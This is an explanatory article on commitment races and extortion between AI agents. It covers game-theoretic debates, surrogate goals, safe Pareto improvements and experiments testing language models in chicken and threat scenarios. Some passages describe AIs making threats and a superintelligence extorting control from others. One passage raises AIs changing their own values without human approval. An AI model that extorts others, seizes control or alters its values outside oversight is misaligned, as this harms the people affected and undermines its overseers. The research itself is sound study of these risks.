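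The worse a crash would be for A, the smaller the chance of one B needs to deter A. If a crash is worth −97 to each player, B needs to dare only about 2 per cent of the time.

B also has to prove that it will follow the policy. When the cars meet, swerving is worth 1 to B and daring is worth −9, so B will want to swerve even if the dice roll requires it to dare. A can't confirm a probability of 1/7 by watching B once, but it could by reading B's code, if the program is simple enough to read and is the one controlling the car.

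B's calculation also depends on A's payoffs. If A's owner has changed its AI's goals, B should use the owner's payoffs, although inspecting the AI would reveal only the AI's. Suppose the owner has added 11 to the AI's utility for a crash, raising it from −9 to 2. The AI then expects 5*s* + 2(1 − *s*) from daring, and B could bring that below 3 only by crashing more than two-thirds of the time. But the owner, who decided whether to retrain the AI, still values a crash at −9, so a crash probability slightly above one in seven is enough to make the retraining unprofitable.

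### Would capable agents race at all?

Yudkowsky used his rule to argue that commitment races arise only among agents that respond foolishly to an apparent commitment. If B responds to a demand for $6 the same way no matter when A committed to it, A gains nothing by committing early. He had developed an alternative decision theory because he doubted that two perfectly rational agents who understood each other would have to defect in the prisoner's dilemma, and he recommended similar doubt about whether such agents would have to race to commit. He expected some correct version of his reasoning to cover every case. Later in the discussion, he said he was describing properties a solution must have and could not derive the solution from first principles.

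Dai was less sure that a good solution exists, even in theory. He had been thinking about the problem on and off since 2009, and he said others who worked on it had got stuck at about the same place. Yudkowsky had explained what he would do in one game, but Dai didn't know how to turn that into a decision theory, even an informal one. He also thought it plausible that agents would just try to win the races as cleverly as they could, perhaps with some trade and cooperation.

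*On Functional Decision Theory* identifies a related gap in a theory by Yudkowsky and Soares. Under their theory, an agent asks what would happen if its decision procedure produced a particular answer, both in its own reasoning and in others' predictions of it. If the procedure actually produces "refuse", it is mathematically false that it produces "pay", and the theory doesn't explain how to work out what would happen if it did. B needs to answer this kind of question to know how many threats its refusal prevents.

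Kokotajlo agreed with Yudkowsky that agents worthy of being called rational would probably handle such cases well, but he was less confident about the AIs that people will actually build. An expert asked today how a rational agent should act would probably recommend a standard theory in which the agent makes the best response to its opponent. Developers might build an AI that follows such a theory, or a young AI might learn it from its surroundings.

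Kokotajlo suggested giving an AI a classifier that recognises exploitation and a rule against doing anything the classifier flags. He was fairly optimistic about the long run. He observed that most people would pay a ransom for someone they love, yet kidnapping is rare in most countries because governments suppress it, and he thought societies of AIs might create similar norms. Dai was not reassured, because people often give in to threats and AIs that learn from people might do the same. He also thought the consequences could be worse than in human history, because human exploiters have to keep their victims alive to work, but a superintelligence could demand that its victims build an AI loyal to it and hand over control.

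DiGiovanni (2023), in *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory*, raised a more basic objection. A fair policy protects B if nearly all capable agents adopt it, or if A chooses its own policy in response to B's. But B has deliberately avoided choosing its policy in response to A's, and A may do the same. A may then make an unconditional demand, reasoning that many targets will comply.

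A could even use Yudkowsky's method in reverse. Suppose A thinks $6 is its fair share and announces that it will agree to an equal split with a probability slightly below 4/5. If B insists on $5, its expected payoff is slightly less than the $4 it would get by accepting A's standard. Each policy would work against a player who adapted to it, but neither player adapts if both have already fixed their policies. Yudkowsky replied to arguments of this kind that sufficiently capable agents would not reward an opponent for trying to outthink them.

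DiGiovanni doubted that capable agents would all converge on one way of bargaining. Two AIs could accept the same decision theory and still model a dispute differently or pay attention to different evidence. He expected smart agents to mostly avoid catastrophic conflict, since a wider range of agents will accept fair demands than unfair ones. But he thought these arguments didn't justify so much confidence.

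He also examined Yudkowsky's earlier proposal, in which B answers an unfair demand with a series of counter-offers. B might start with 100 for each player, then offer 98 for itself and 99 for A, then 96 and 98. A does the same, starting from what it considers fair, and they settle where the two series meet. A can't gain by holding out, because each new offer from B is also worse for A.

In DiGiovanni's example of how this could fail, a misaligned AI called Clippy faces another AI called Friendly. Clippy is confident that Friendly will back down if there is a risk of serious conflict. Agreeing to the procedure would remove that risk, and Friendly might then demand more, so Clippy declines. Friendly could promise not to demand more, but it would have to prove what it would have demanded if Clippy had declined, which is harder to verify than most commitments.

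### Choosing a policy before learning the facts

Some writers hope that AIs will avoid these problems by being updateless, which means following the policy that looked best before they learned the facts of their situation. The usual example is a bet on a fair coin. If it lands heads, you may choose to pay $100. If it lands tails, you receive $1,000, but only if you would have paid on heads. Before the toss, a policy of paying is worth 0.5 × $1,000 − 0.5 × $100 = $450. Once the coin has landed heads, paying only loses you $100, but an updateless agent pays anyway. For the same reason, it can refuse a threat without committing beforehand, if refusing looked best before it knew that anyone would threaten it.

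This works less well when both players are updateless. Soto argues in *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems* that an agent has to choose between using what it learns about a rival and keeping the rival from exploiting its response. Suppose each player in chicken starts out believing the other is 10 per cent likely to dare. That is below the 1/6 threshold, so both decide to dare. Neither lets later information change its decision, and they crash.

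One reader of Kokotajlo's post proposed a similar approach, in which a driver wears a blindfold and carries a scanner that beeps if the other car swerves. The other driver would gain nothing by throwing out his own steering wheel, because the blindfolded driver wouldn't know. Kokotajlo replied that wearing a blindfold is much like making a commitment, since the driver binds himself to act on what he already believes. Two such drivers can still crash if each starts out confident that the other will swerve.

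Yudkowsky objected to Soto's picture of updateless agents as afraid of information, arguing that they can safely learn anything because they respond to each fact as their past selves would have wanted. But the players in the chicken example crash even if each knows exactly what the other has committed to, because both are acting on their earlier beliefs.

DiGiovanni thought that updatelessness could prevent some foolish commitments. Suppose an AI had committed to punishing any departure from the Nash solution only because it had never considered another fair standard. It could instead do what a wiser version of its earlier self would have chosen, but it would still have an incentive to ignore a rival's demands.

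Greater intelligence may not remove the problem either, although superintelligences will probably solve many problems that seem impossible to people. Soto points out that as an AI gets better at game theory, the rivals it has to predict may improve too. He thought it less than 50 per cent likely that most superintelligences would settle on the same degree of updatelessness and coordinate easily.

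### A technical solution and its flaw

*Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* (2025), whose title refers to artificial superintelligence, argues that agents don't have to commit in a hurry and can think carefully first. An agent only has to commit before it reads its rivals' commitments, and before its own reasoning takes so much computation to simulate that they can't read its commitment. But DiGiovanni had already argued that AIs may face high-stakes negotiations, and pressure to commit, well before they are capable enough to do this.

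In the post's solution, both sides commit to demanding a share of a pie without looking at each other's commitments, and to a limited punishment if their demands total more than 100 per cent. Suppose each demands 51 per cent. Each destroys whatever the other takes above 49 per cent, plus half a percentage point for every point its own share falls short of 51. If both end up with *x* per cent, then *x* = 49 − 0.5(51 − *x*), so *x* = 47. Their demands exceeded the pie by 2 points and they lose 6 points in all, but they avoid a war.

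The extra punishment is necessary for the same reason that Yudkowsky's target accepts with *slightly less* than 5/6 probability. If B just cut A back to 49 per cent, A could demand 70 in the hope that B had asked for only 30, and would lose nothing if it was wrong.

Within days, the post's author found what might be a fatal flaw. In discussions of these races, a "rock" is an agent that has made itself unable to respond to anything. Suppose B adds an exception to its policy and yields to any rock that made its demand without knowing about the exception. This helps B and can't encourage anyone to become a rock, because the exception doesn't apply to agents that knew about it. But if many agents reason like this, becoming a rock without knowing about the exception is a winning strategy, and the race returns. The author still thought limited punishment could keep a small overlap from becoming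 a disaster.

A reader argued that when B refuses a rock's demand, it is really responding to whoever decided to become the rock. If most rocks are former agents that wanted to exploit others, targets will learn to suspect all rocks, and becoming a rock will stop working as a way to exploit them. The author thought this might be right, but only if targets' refusals somehow influence the decision to become a rock, even though the targets may be too complex for the future rock to simulate.

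### Extortion or hard bargaining?

A target that refuses only threats or unfair demands needs to recognise them. A borrower who ignored every demand backed by a penalty would lose his house, because the bank can repossess it and sell it to someone else. Parfit called a statement like the bank's a warning, because carrying it out would not harm the speaker.

A threat can look like a warning if A has retrained its AI to enjoy punishing a refusal. One critic of refusal policies pointed out that a sensible driver swerves to avoid a rolling boulder or a charging animal, which gives a threatener a reason to seem equally mindless. A defender replied that a driser should swerve for natural boulders, but not for ones that somebody created to make him swerve. To follow this advice, B has to know both what goals A's AI has and how it came to have them.

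Even with that history, whether a demand is extortion or hard bargaining depends on a baseline: what A would have done if it couldn't get a concession. Suppose A has been giving B free computing time worth $30 to B, and now demands $20 to continue. If supplying the time costs A $5, A would have a reason to stop even if B could never pay, so this is hard bargaining. If supplying it costs nothing and disconnecting B would cost A $1, A's only reason to stop is to get money out of B, so this is extortion. B would lose $30 in either case. A could also move the service to a more expensive data centre before making its demand, so that stopping really would save it money.

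A target can lose by wrongly refusing as well as by wrongly paying. In the example of damage to B's property, suppose flat refusal deters every extortionist, but some demands for $15 come from parties that would still cause the $40 of damage if B refused. B loses less by paying everyone if those parties make more than 37.5 per cent of the demands.

Chicken has more than one plausible baseline for judging whether a commitment is extortion. A would drive straight if B were not on the road, so A's commitment to drive straight can look like ordinary self-interest. But A would swerve if B were certain to drive straight, so the same commitment can look like an attempt to extract a concession. If B refuses only extortion, it would swerve under the first baseline and drive straight under the second.

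## Can commitments be designed so that failed threats do less harm?

A target that refuses threats still suffers when somebody carries one out. B loses $40 in the extortion example, and each player gets −9 from a crash in chicken. Several researchers have looked for commitments that reduce this damage without changing how often players make threats or give in to them.

### Burning money instead of buying advertisements

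Suppose A and B run competing businesses. A announces that it will spend $100 on negative advertisements about B unless B leaves the local market. Leaving would cost B $150 and gain A $150, while the advertisements would cost B $400. These amounts are ten times those in the extortion example. B has delegated the decision to an AI.

Before any threat arrives, B gives its AI the extra goal of stopping A from burning $100 of A's own money. The AI cares about this exactly as much as about stopping $100 of negative advertisements. This is a surrogate goal, an added goal that draws threats towards something the AI's principal does not care about. The table shows the dollar value of each outcome.

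| | Worth to A | Worth to B | Worth to B's AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| **The AI gives in** | 150 | −150 | −150 |
| **The AI refuses and A runs the advertisements** | −100 | −400 | −400 |
| **The AI refuses and A burns $100** | −100 | 0 | −400 |

If the AI gives in 60 per cent of the time, A expects 0.6 × 150 − 0.4 × 100 = $50 from either threat, so A loses nothing by threatening to burn money instead. B's average loss falls from 0.6 × 150 + 0.4 × 400 = $250 to 0.6 × 150 = $90.

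The choice between burning money and buying advertisements comes from *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues, 2026). According to Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*, Caspar Oesterheld proposed the idea of surrogate goals in unpublished work in 2016, and Tobias Baumann named it in a 2017 blog post.

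A neither gains nor loses by switching to the new threat, so it may stay with the advertisements. To encourage the switch, B could make its AI slightly less willing to give in to ordinary threats. But if A failed to notice the surrogate goal, the AI would then respond differently to threats that can really hurt B. A research agenda from the Center on Long-Term Risk suggests making the surrogate threat slightly cheaper for A to carry out instead. If the AI treats burning $95 as it treats $100 of advertisements, A expects 0.6 × 150 − 0.4 × 95 = $52 and has a reason to switch.

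A also has to believe that B's AI really has the new goal, and B has a motive to fake it. When A threatens only to burn its own money, B would like its AI to refuse, because B loses nothing if A carries out the threat. Suppose A thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that the goal is fake and the AI will ignore the threat. The threat then succeeds 54 per cent of the time and is worth 0.54 × 150 − 0.46 × 100 = $35 to A, so A goes back to threatening to run the advertisements. B could offset A's doubt by further lowering the amount A has to threaten to burn. If the AI treated burning $67 as equivalent to $100 of advertisements, A would be about as well off as before. With better ways to verify an AI's goals, B would not have to lower the amount so much.

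If A doesn't believe in the surrogate goal at all, B is no worse off than it would have been without one. Baumann points out in *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats* that the AI still has its original goal and reacts to threats against it as before. He advises announcing the surrogate goal before adopting it, because an AI that already has the goal would rather keep it secret than risk attracting threats.

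### Choosing a surrogate goal

In Baumann's example, an agent that fears death also comes to care strongly about preventing the existence of a platinum sphere exactly 42.82 centimetres across. Such spheres don't normally occur, so the new goal won't distract the agent from its other goals. Alternatively, the agent could object only to spheres that somebody makes to carry out a threat, but it would then have to distinguish threats from offers of trade, which is hard to do reliably.

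The surrogate goal should be unrelated to what the agent already values. If it were to prevent murder, a death threat would target both the surrogate and the agent's original goals. Even with an unrelated goal, a threatener seeking maximum pressure might threaten both death and the sphere. Baumann therefore suggests making the agent's dislike grow with the size of the sphere, so that a threatener who wants more pressure can threaten to make a bigger sphere instead of also threatening death.

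Keeping threats exactly as attractive as they were is harder. If the surrogate goal makes threats less profitable, threateners may punish the agent for adopting it by targeting the original goal. If it makes threats more profitable, it encourages extortion. The balance can also shift over time, since improvements in mining might make platinum spheres cheap. Burning money avoids that problem because burning $100 always costs $100.

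Eliezer Yudkowsky, who independently proposed a similar idea, argued that the fix would not last, because an agent that really cares about platinum spheres has a reason to protect that goal with another surrogate, or to delete it so that nobody can threaten it. Baumann replied that the agent could bind itself not to change its goals again, perhaps by valuing its current goals for their own sake. He was unsure how to do this without also blocking changes that the agent might need for other reasons.

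### Improving every outcome without predicting any of them

A surrogate goal is a special case of a safe Pareto improvement, which is a change to a game that is certain to leave every player at least as well off as the original game would have, however the original would have been played. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2021) gave the first formal account, for games in which each player sends a representative and doesn't know what the representatives will do.

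When both players expect to win at chicken, they will turn down a fair coin toss, but they can still agree on a safe Pareto improvement without agreeing on who would have won.

In Oesterheld and Conitzer's example, two countries want the same oil-rich desert, and each appoints a commission to decide whether to demand it. If both send armies, their payoffs are as follows.

| | Country 2 demands | Country 2 refrains |
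|---|---|---|
| **Country 1 demands** | −3, −3 | 2, 0 |
| **Country 1 refrains** | 0, 2 | 1, 1 |

Either country could instead send only its leader, without an army. But a country with an army would invade an unarmed one, so going unarmed is strictly dominated. If neither country has an army, the payoffs are the same as in the table, except that two conflicting demands lead to a harmless dispute worth 1 to each country.

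The two parliaments can therefore tell their commissions to leave the armies at home and to treat a dispute between unarmed leaders as if it were worth −3. Each parliament's instructions apply only if the other parliament gives the same ones. The commissions then face the same payoffs as in the table, so they have no reason to demand the desert more or less often than before. If they would have gone to war, they now have a dispute that harms nobody.

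In the mixed equilibrium, each commission demands the desert one time in four, so war would break out one time in 16. Replacing war with a harmless dispute raises each country's expected payoff from 0.75 to 1. The countries don't need to know these probabilities, because the change helps them whenever war would have happened and doesn't hurt them otherwise.

The argument rests on two assumptions about the representatives:

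- They never play strictly dominated actions, and removing those actions from the game doesn't change what they do.
- Once those actions are gone, they play games of the same structure alike. Two games have the same structure if we can turn one into the other by renaming the actions, multiplying each player's payoffs by a positive number and adding a constant.

Both assumptions are plausible for ordinary games, but the one about dominated actions can fail when representatives can make their own commitments. For example, programs that read each other's code can cooperate in the prisoner's dilemma, even though cooperation is a dominated action. Oesterheld and Conitzer therefore assume in most cases that representatives can't commit or delegate further. This is a serious restriction, since AI representatives might be able to make the same kinds of commitments as the principals who sent them.

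The assumption about structure can fail if names matter. Schelling observed that people often coordinate on whatever option stands out, which he called a focal point. A commission might therefore behave differently if the word "army" were removed from its instructions, even if all the numbers stayed the same. Oesterheld and Conitzer suggest counting such context as part of the game. Two games with different contexts would then have different structures, and the argument would need a way to transfer the context from one to the other.

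### A game of chicken with a cheaper crash

The chicken table used throughout is part of a larger game that Sauerberg and Oesterheld call Chicken with Concede.

| | Column player dares | Column player swerves | Column player concedes |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Row player dares** | −9, −9 | 5, 1 | 8, 0 |
| **Row player swerves** | 1, 5 | 3, 3 | 8, 0 |

Conceding is strictly dominated in the ordinary game, but it produces the highest total payoff, 8 compared with 6 when one or both players swerve. The players can use it if the row player promises to share the gain. We assume that they can transfer utility to each other as if it were money.

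They do this through a token game. Each player privately writes "dare" or "swerve" on a piece of paper, and both turn their papers over at the same time. The words have no effect by themselves, but the players have already promised what to do for each pair.

| What the papers say | Promised actions | Promised payment | Old payoffs | New payoffs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Both "dare"** | Both dare with probability 5/12, otherwise both swerve | None | −9, −9 | −2, −2 |
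| **Row "dare", column "swerve"** | Row dares, column concedes | Row pays 3 | 5, 1 | 5, 3 |
| **Row "swerve", column "dare"** | Row dares, column concedes | Row pays 5 | 1, 5 | 3, 5 |
| **Both "swerve"** | Row dares, column concedes | Row pays 4 | 3, 3 | 4, 4 |

Each old payoff *v* has become 0.5*v* + 2.5. The crash payoff is now 0.5 × (−9) + 2.5 = −2. This equals the lottery's expected payoff, 5/12 × (−9) + 7/12 × 3 = −2. No payoff is lower than before.

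The players' incentives stay the same. If the column player writes "dare" with probability *p*, the row player expects 5 − 7*p* from "dare" and 4 − *p* from "swerve". These payoffs are equal when *p* = 1/6, as in the original game. In the mixed equilibrium, each player's expected payoff rises from 2.67 to 3.83, and the chance of a real crash falls from 2.8 to 1.2 per cent.

Removing the crash entirely would lead the players to write "dare" more often. If the same rule applies to both players, it can also only reduce the harm from a crash so far. Suppose the rule multiplies payoffs by *m*, then adds a constant to keep the winner's 5 at 5. The loser's 1 becomes 5 − 4*m*, so together they get 10 − 4*m*. They have at most 8 to share, so *m* can't be below one half.

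The same method fails in ordinary chicken, which has no option to concede. In each of the three outcomes that avoid a crash, the players already split all 6 available units, so neither can gain unless the other loses. A rule that leaves 5, 3 and 1 unchanged must also leave −9 unchanged.

Sauerberg and Oesterheld show that an outside party can overcome this obstacle in almost any game whose total payoff varies. Suppose an outsider thinks both players will write "dare" one time in 36, and pays each of them 1/3 in advance. If both write "dare", they both swerve, which is worth 3 to each, and each pays the outsider 12, leaving each player with −9 + 1/3. Every other payoff also rises by 1/3. The outsider expects to receive 24/36 = 2/3, which covers the advance payments, and nobody crashes. But the players could cheat the outsider by secretly agreeing to write "swerve", so the outsider would need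 some protection against collusion.

### Promises that others can check by watching

In the desert example, each country has to verify that the other's commission treats a harmless dispute as if it were a war, whereas an observer of a token game only needs to see what the players wrote, how the lottery came out, what they did and what they paid. *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2025) calls commitments of the second kind "ex post verifiable", because others can detect a breach by observing the game. The players can use a public source of random numbers for the lottery so that neither can rig it.

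This requires much less than proving a utility function. Nobody has to inspect an AI's weights, and the players can take part themselves instead of sending representatives whose goals others can read. Courts can also enforce such promises more easily, because a judge can establish whether a country sent its navy but not what utility its AI assigned to doing so.

Sauerberg and Oesterheld give the example of two countries disputing a seaway that melting ice has opened. Each country can claim the whole seaway or only the disputed part, and can send its navy or make an announcement. Claiming the whole seaway is strictly dominated, because a country that does so alone provokes international outrage. That leaves a version of chicken over the disputed part. If one country sends its navy and the other only makes an announcement, the first gets 5 and the second gets 0. If both make announcements,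 they share control and get 2 each, and if both send their navies, they go to war and get −10 each.

The countries can improve on this by using outcomes they would never reach by themselves. If both claim the whole seaway but only one sends its navy, that country gets 8 and the other gets −1. A lottery that gives this advantage to the winner with probability 2/3 and to the loser with probability 1/3 is worth 5 to the winner and 2 to the loser. Each payoff *v* becomes 0.6*v* + 2, so the loser gains 2 and the winner loses nothing. The paper's table gives −5.5 for the outcome in which both write down their navies, but its rule gives −4, which the countries could achieve by tossing a fair coin to choose between joint control and war.

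Enforcement is harder than detection in one respect. If both players in chicken have written "dare", both would rather swerve than accept a 5/12 chance of a crash. Neither would complain if the other broke its promise, so a court might never hear of the breach. If the players expect not to hold each other to the promise, writing "dare" becomes less dangerous and they will do it more often. To prevent this, someone else would have to insist on the lottery. Representatives with changed goals avoid this weakness because they actually regard the outcome as bad, although their goals are harder to verify.

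Sauerberg and Oesterheld also consider players who can credibly reveal what they would have done by default. These players could agree to both swerve whenever both would have dared. This works in ordinary chicken, where token games with payments do not. But it requires that players can prove their default choices and that they don't become more willing to dare because they expect the agreement to prevent a crash.

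### Would each player agree to take part?

All players gain if they adopt the same safe Pareto improvement, but a player might still refuse because it fears that others will bargain harder. DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé study this problem in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games*. Each player in their program games chooses the program that seems best given its beliefs about the others, and those beliefs may be wrong.

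They add a renegotiation step to each player's original program:

1. The program checks whether its opponent is also willing to renegotiate. If not, it acts as it would have done originally.
2. If both are willing, each works out what their original programs would have done against each other.
3. If that outcome is wasteful and both propose the same improvement, they carry out the improvement. Otherwise they keep to the original outcome.

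The paper proves that a player never expects to lose by adding this step, provided the player is certain that nobody will punish it for being willing to renegotiate. Under similar assumptions, players are also willing to accept improvements at least up to the point where each gets the lowest payoff it could get in any efficient outcome. In chicken that payoff is 1, so when both programs dare, both players would get at least 1 instead of −9. They could get exactly 1 each through a lottery in which they crash one time in six and otherwise both swerve.

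A player who gets 1 after a failed demand does no better than if it had yielded, so the offer to renegotiate doesn't give an aggressive opponent a better deal than yielding would have.

However, players who expect to renegotiate may choose more aggressive original programs. If renegotiation makes a clash worth 1 to each player, daring gives a player 5 if the other swerves and 1 if the other dares, while swerving gives 3 and 1. Daring is then never worse than swerving. If both players therefore dare, each gets 1, less than the 2.67 they expected in the mixed equilibrium without renegotiation. The token game with payments avoids this by keeping the crash bad enough, relative to the other outcomes, to discourage daring.

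The Center on Long-Term Risk compares the danger to moral hazard, the tendency of insured people to take more risks. It expects players to join such a scheme only if their opponents' demands don't rise as a result. One possible condition is that an opponent must demand the same amount whether or not the player takes part. A stricter condition compares the opponent's demand with what it would have demanded if it had known beforehand that the player would stay out. An AI that always demands 60 per cent meets the first condition, but it fails the second if it would have demanded only 50 per cent had it known the player would stay out. Checking either condition requires evidence about what the AI would have done in a situation that never arose.

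A surrogate goal might make this easier to check. An AI that is as averse to burned money as to hostile advertisements has no reason to raise its demands, so an opponent may only need to verify the goal. But the AI has to set the demands itself, because an owner who knows that failed talks will harm only the surrogate has little reason to be moderate. Timing therefore matters, and the Center on Long-Term Risk worries that developers could accidentally rule out surrogate goals, for example by forbidding an AI to change its values without human approval.

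The agenda also lists gaps in the proofs, which assume that players commit independently and can read each other's programs exactly. An opponent who can tell only that a player uses safe Pareto improvements might push harder against anyone who does. Players may also insist on different improvements, which would create a new bargaining problem over which one to use. The guaranteed payoff in DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé's paper limits the damage from such a disagreement but doesn't settle it.

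### Giving a language model a surrogate goal

Oesterheld and colleagues tested whether language models can follow a surrogate goal. They used GPT-4 to write 101 scenarios, which they filtered and corrected by hand. In one, a fraudulent company threatens to spend money spreading damaging rumours about a restaurant owner unless he buys a listing in its directory. In the surrogate version, the company threatens to burn the same amount of its own money. Each scenario also has a version with a pointless threat, such as spending $100 on baking pineapple pizzas.

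The researchers compared four methods:

- **Simple prompt.** They explained surrogate goals to the model and told it to adopt one.
- **Fine-tuning.** They trained the model further on examples, so that it answered surrogate threats as it had answered ordinary ones.
- **Three separate steps.** The model first decided whether a scenario contained a surrogate threat. If it did, the model rewrote it as an ordinary threat in a fresh conversation, then responded to the rewritten version in another.
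- **Three steps with a trained translator.** This was the same procedure, with a model that they had fine-tuned to do the rewriting.

Because the conversations are separate, the model has no information that the threat is harmless when it decides how to respond. With that information, it might be less likely to give in, and the threatener would then have no reason to use the surrogate.

The tests used Claude 3 Opus and versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 from 2023 and 2024, and only GPT-3.5 was fine-tuned. These models were far behind the best available when the paper appeared in April 2026, so the results are weak evidence of how well current models would do.

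The researchers sampled 20 responses to each threat and measured how often the model gave in. They subtracted its original rate for ordinary threats from its rate for surrogate threats after the change, squared the difference, and averaged the result over the scenarios. If a model gives in to ordinary threats 60 per cent of the time and to surrogate threats 50 per cent of the time, the squared difference is 0.1² = 0.01. An average of 0.001 corresponds to a gap of about 3 percentage points. With only 20 samples, identical behaviour can look different by chance. The researchers corrected for this, which made some estimates slightly negative.

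Fine-tuning matched the original responses most closely. The three-step method was nearly as close, and the simple prompt did much worse. But GPT-3.5 often refused to rewrite threats, so only 55 of its 101 scenarios gave usable results for the three-step method. Fine-tuning and the three-step method also left responses to ordinary threats almost unchanged, while the simple prompt altered them.

An AI with this surrogate goal should not start protecting money from fire in everyday life. To test this, the researchers wrote 1,216 situations in which money might burn but nobody was threatening the AI's user, and estimated how much each method changed the model's choices.

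| Method | Approximate change in choices |
|---|---|
| **Three separate steps** | 1 to 5 percentage points |
| **Simple prompt, with written reasoning** | Just over 5 percentage points |
| **Fine-tuning** | 9 percentage points |
| **Simple prompt, without written reasoning** | More than 10 percentage points |

The simple prompt also made Claude 3 Opus do much worse on some standard ability tests, apparently because the model refused more questions, though GPT-4's scores did not fall. Fine-tuning and the three-step method had little or no effect on these tests. Oesterheld and colleagues favoured the three-step method because it had the fewest side effects.

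In preliminary tests, the researchers also found that even strong models often gave in to pointless threats as readily as to ordinary ones. They suggest this is because training data rarely contains truly pointless threats. If someone in a story demands $100 and threatens to bake nine very salty loaves, the target probably has some reason to mind. Other models never gave in to any threat. The researchers added instructions to correct both habits, since a model that treats all threats alike would pass the main test without having a surrogate goal. The "original" behaviour that the methods had to reproduce was therefore partly a product of these instructions.

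No AI played the threatener in these tests, so they don't show whether a threatener would believe the surrogate goal was real or choose to target it. The scenarios also gave the target only two options. A real business might answer hostile advertisements with favourable ones, but it is unclear what the equivalent response to burning money would be.

### Threats that miss the surrogate

A threatener may prefer the original target for reasons that the AI's owner can't see. *Surrogate goals and private information* (Baumann, 2019) considers a threatener who alone knows how much it would lose from each threat, including through damage to its reputation and the reactions of third parties.

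Suppose B's AI gives in half the time. Running the advertisements costs every threatener $100, but some would also lose $60 in reputation, and B can't tell which ones. Without a surrogate goal, a threatener with no reputation cost expects to gain 0.5 × 150 − 0.5 × 100 = $25, so it makes the threat. A threatener with the reputation cost expects 0.5 × 150 − 0.5 × 160 = −$5, so it doesn't.

B must decide how much burned money its AI should treat as equal to the advertisements. If B chooses $100, burning money is worth $25 to both threateners, so the one that used to leave B alone starts making threats. If B chooses $160, burning money is worth −$5 to both, so the threatener with no hidden cost keeps using advertisements. No single amount draws both threateners to the surrogate while leaving threats as attractive to each as before.

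A surrogate goal could still benefit B even if it made threats more frequent. An ordinary threat costs B 0.5 × 150 + 0.5 × 400 = $275 on average, and a surrogate threat costs it 0.5 × 150 = $75. If every threat moves to the surrogate, B loses more overall only if threats become more than 3.7 times as frequent. But the additional threats may harm other people who have no surrogate goals.

Threateners may also ignore the surrogate when a threat affects several people. Baumann gives the example of relatives who all want Alice to stay alive. If each adopts a different surrogate goal, a threat against Alice's surrogate pressures only her. A threatener might therefore go back to threatening her life, which pressures the whole family. The relatives could choose related surrogates, but each might then want a different one to avoid threats meant for the others.

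Even if every threat targets the surrogate goal, A still collects whatever B's AI concedes. In the earlier example, a threat raised A's share of $100 from $50 to $65. A perfectly effective surrogate goal would leave that share at $65, because B's AI would give the surrogate threat just as much weight. Similarly, the token game for chicken doesn't determine who writes "dare", although losing now does a player less harm. Baumann acknowledged that extortion could still make a malicious agent richer and more powerful.

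B could combine a surrogate goal with a policy of refusing some threats. Baumann suggests adopting the surrogate goal first, so that anyone who punishes B for refusing will aim at the surrogate. But B's AI must refuse threats against the surrogate exactly as often as threats against B's original goals. If it refuses more often when only A's own money is at stake, A has a reason to go back to the advertisements.

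## How do current AI systems behave in chicken and under threat?

The theory of commitment assumes that players work out and choose their best response. Language models learn from human writing and may not do this. In the surrogate-goal tests, for example, some models gave in even to pointless threats, while others never gave in. Researchers have also had models play chicken, act as the leaders of rival nuclear powers, and write programs that read each other's code.

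### Swerving by default

*GT-HARMBENCH* (Cobben, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 1,535 short stories about high-stakes decisions. The stories are based on the MIT AI Risk Repository, a catalogue of about 1,600 risks. GPT-5.1 picked out the risks that involve several parties, matched them to simple two-player games and wrote a story for each match. It then discarded stories that were unrealistic or didn't fit their game. Of the remaining stories, 490 are prisoner's dilemmas and 379 are games of chicken.

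Each story described the four possible outcomes in words and gave a choice of two actions. The same model chose for both sides, in separate conversations with no messages between them. Overall, the two choices produced the best joint outcome 61 per cent of the time. Both sides swerved in 77 per cent of the chicken stories and cooperated in 47 per cent of the prisoner's dilemmas.

The table shows some of the individual results. The last column covers all answers not counted under the other two chicken outcomes, including a few that the researchers couldn't use.

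| | Prisoner's dilemma: both cooperate | Chicken: both swerve | Chicken: one dares | Chicken: crash or unusable answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Claude Opus 4.5** | 98% | 97% | 1% | 2% |
| **GPT-5.2** | 59% | 97% | 3% | 0% |
| **Gemini 3 Flash** | 18% | 95% | 2% | 3% |
| **DeepSeek V3.2** | 8% | 93% | 6% | 1% |
| **Grok 4.1 Fast** | 2% | 40% | 39% | 21% |
| **Qwen3 8B** | 27% | 27% | 31% | 42% |
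| **Average of all 15** | 47% | 77% | 13% | 10% |

DeepSeek V3.2 and Gemini 3 Flash rarely cooperated in the prisoner's dilemma but nearly always swerved in chicken, so a general tendency to cooperate probably explains little of their swerving. They more likely swerved to avoid the crash. Cobben and colleagues had another model classify the written reasoning of four of the models, and preventing a catastrophe came up more often in chicken than in any other game.

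A second comparison supports the same conclusion. When the researchers removed the stories and showed 14 of the models only a table of payoffs, cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma fell by an average of 47 percentage points, but the share of best joint outcomes in chicken rose by an average of 2 points. Some individual models changed much more in chicken. Grok 4.1 Fast did much better without the story, and Llama 3.2 3B, a very small model, did much worse.

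Both players do well when both swerve, but a model known to swerve is easy to exploit. If a rival knows that a model swerves 97 per cent of the time, the payoffs in the chicken table give the rival an expected 5 − 14 × 0.03 = 4.58 from daring and 3 − 2 × 0.03 = 2.94 from swerving. So it can dare without committing itself or proving anything about its goals.

These results describe single decisions, with no earlier or later rounds. The models were also advising a person in a story, so they may act differently when they control something themselves. A check of 2,666 reasoning traces flagged only nine for signs that the model was treating the story as a test. Newer models have replaced the leading ones in the table, and the providers of Grok 4.1 Fast and Gemini 3 Pro withdrew both models before the researchers could rerun them.

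### Telling a model that its rival will swerve

Cobben and colleagues then tried to improve the outcomes by adding a few sentences to each story. They tested five additions on six models, with four wordings of each:

- **Message.** The other party says what it intends to do.
- **Contract.** The other party has signed a binding agreement to take a particular action.
- **Mediator.** A trusted third party privately recommends an action to the model.
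- **Penalties.** Both parties have signed a contract that punishes them for departing from the agreed actions.
- **Payments.** The other party offers money if the model takes a particular action.

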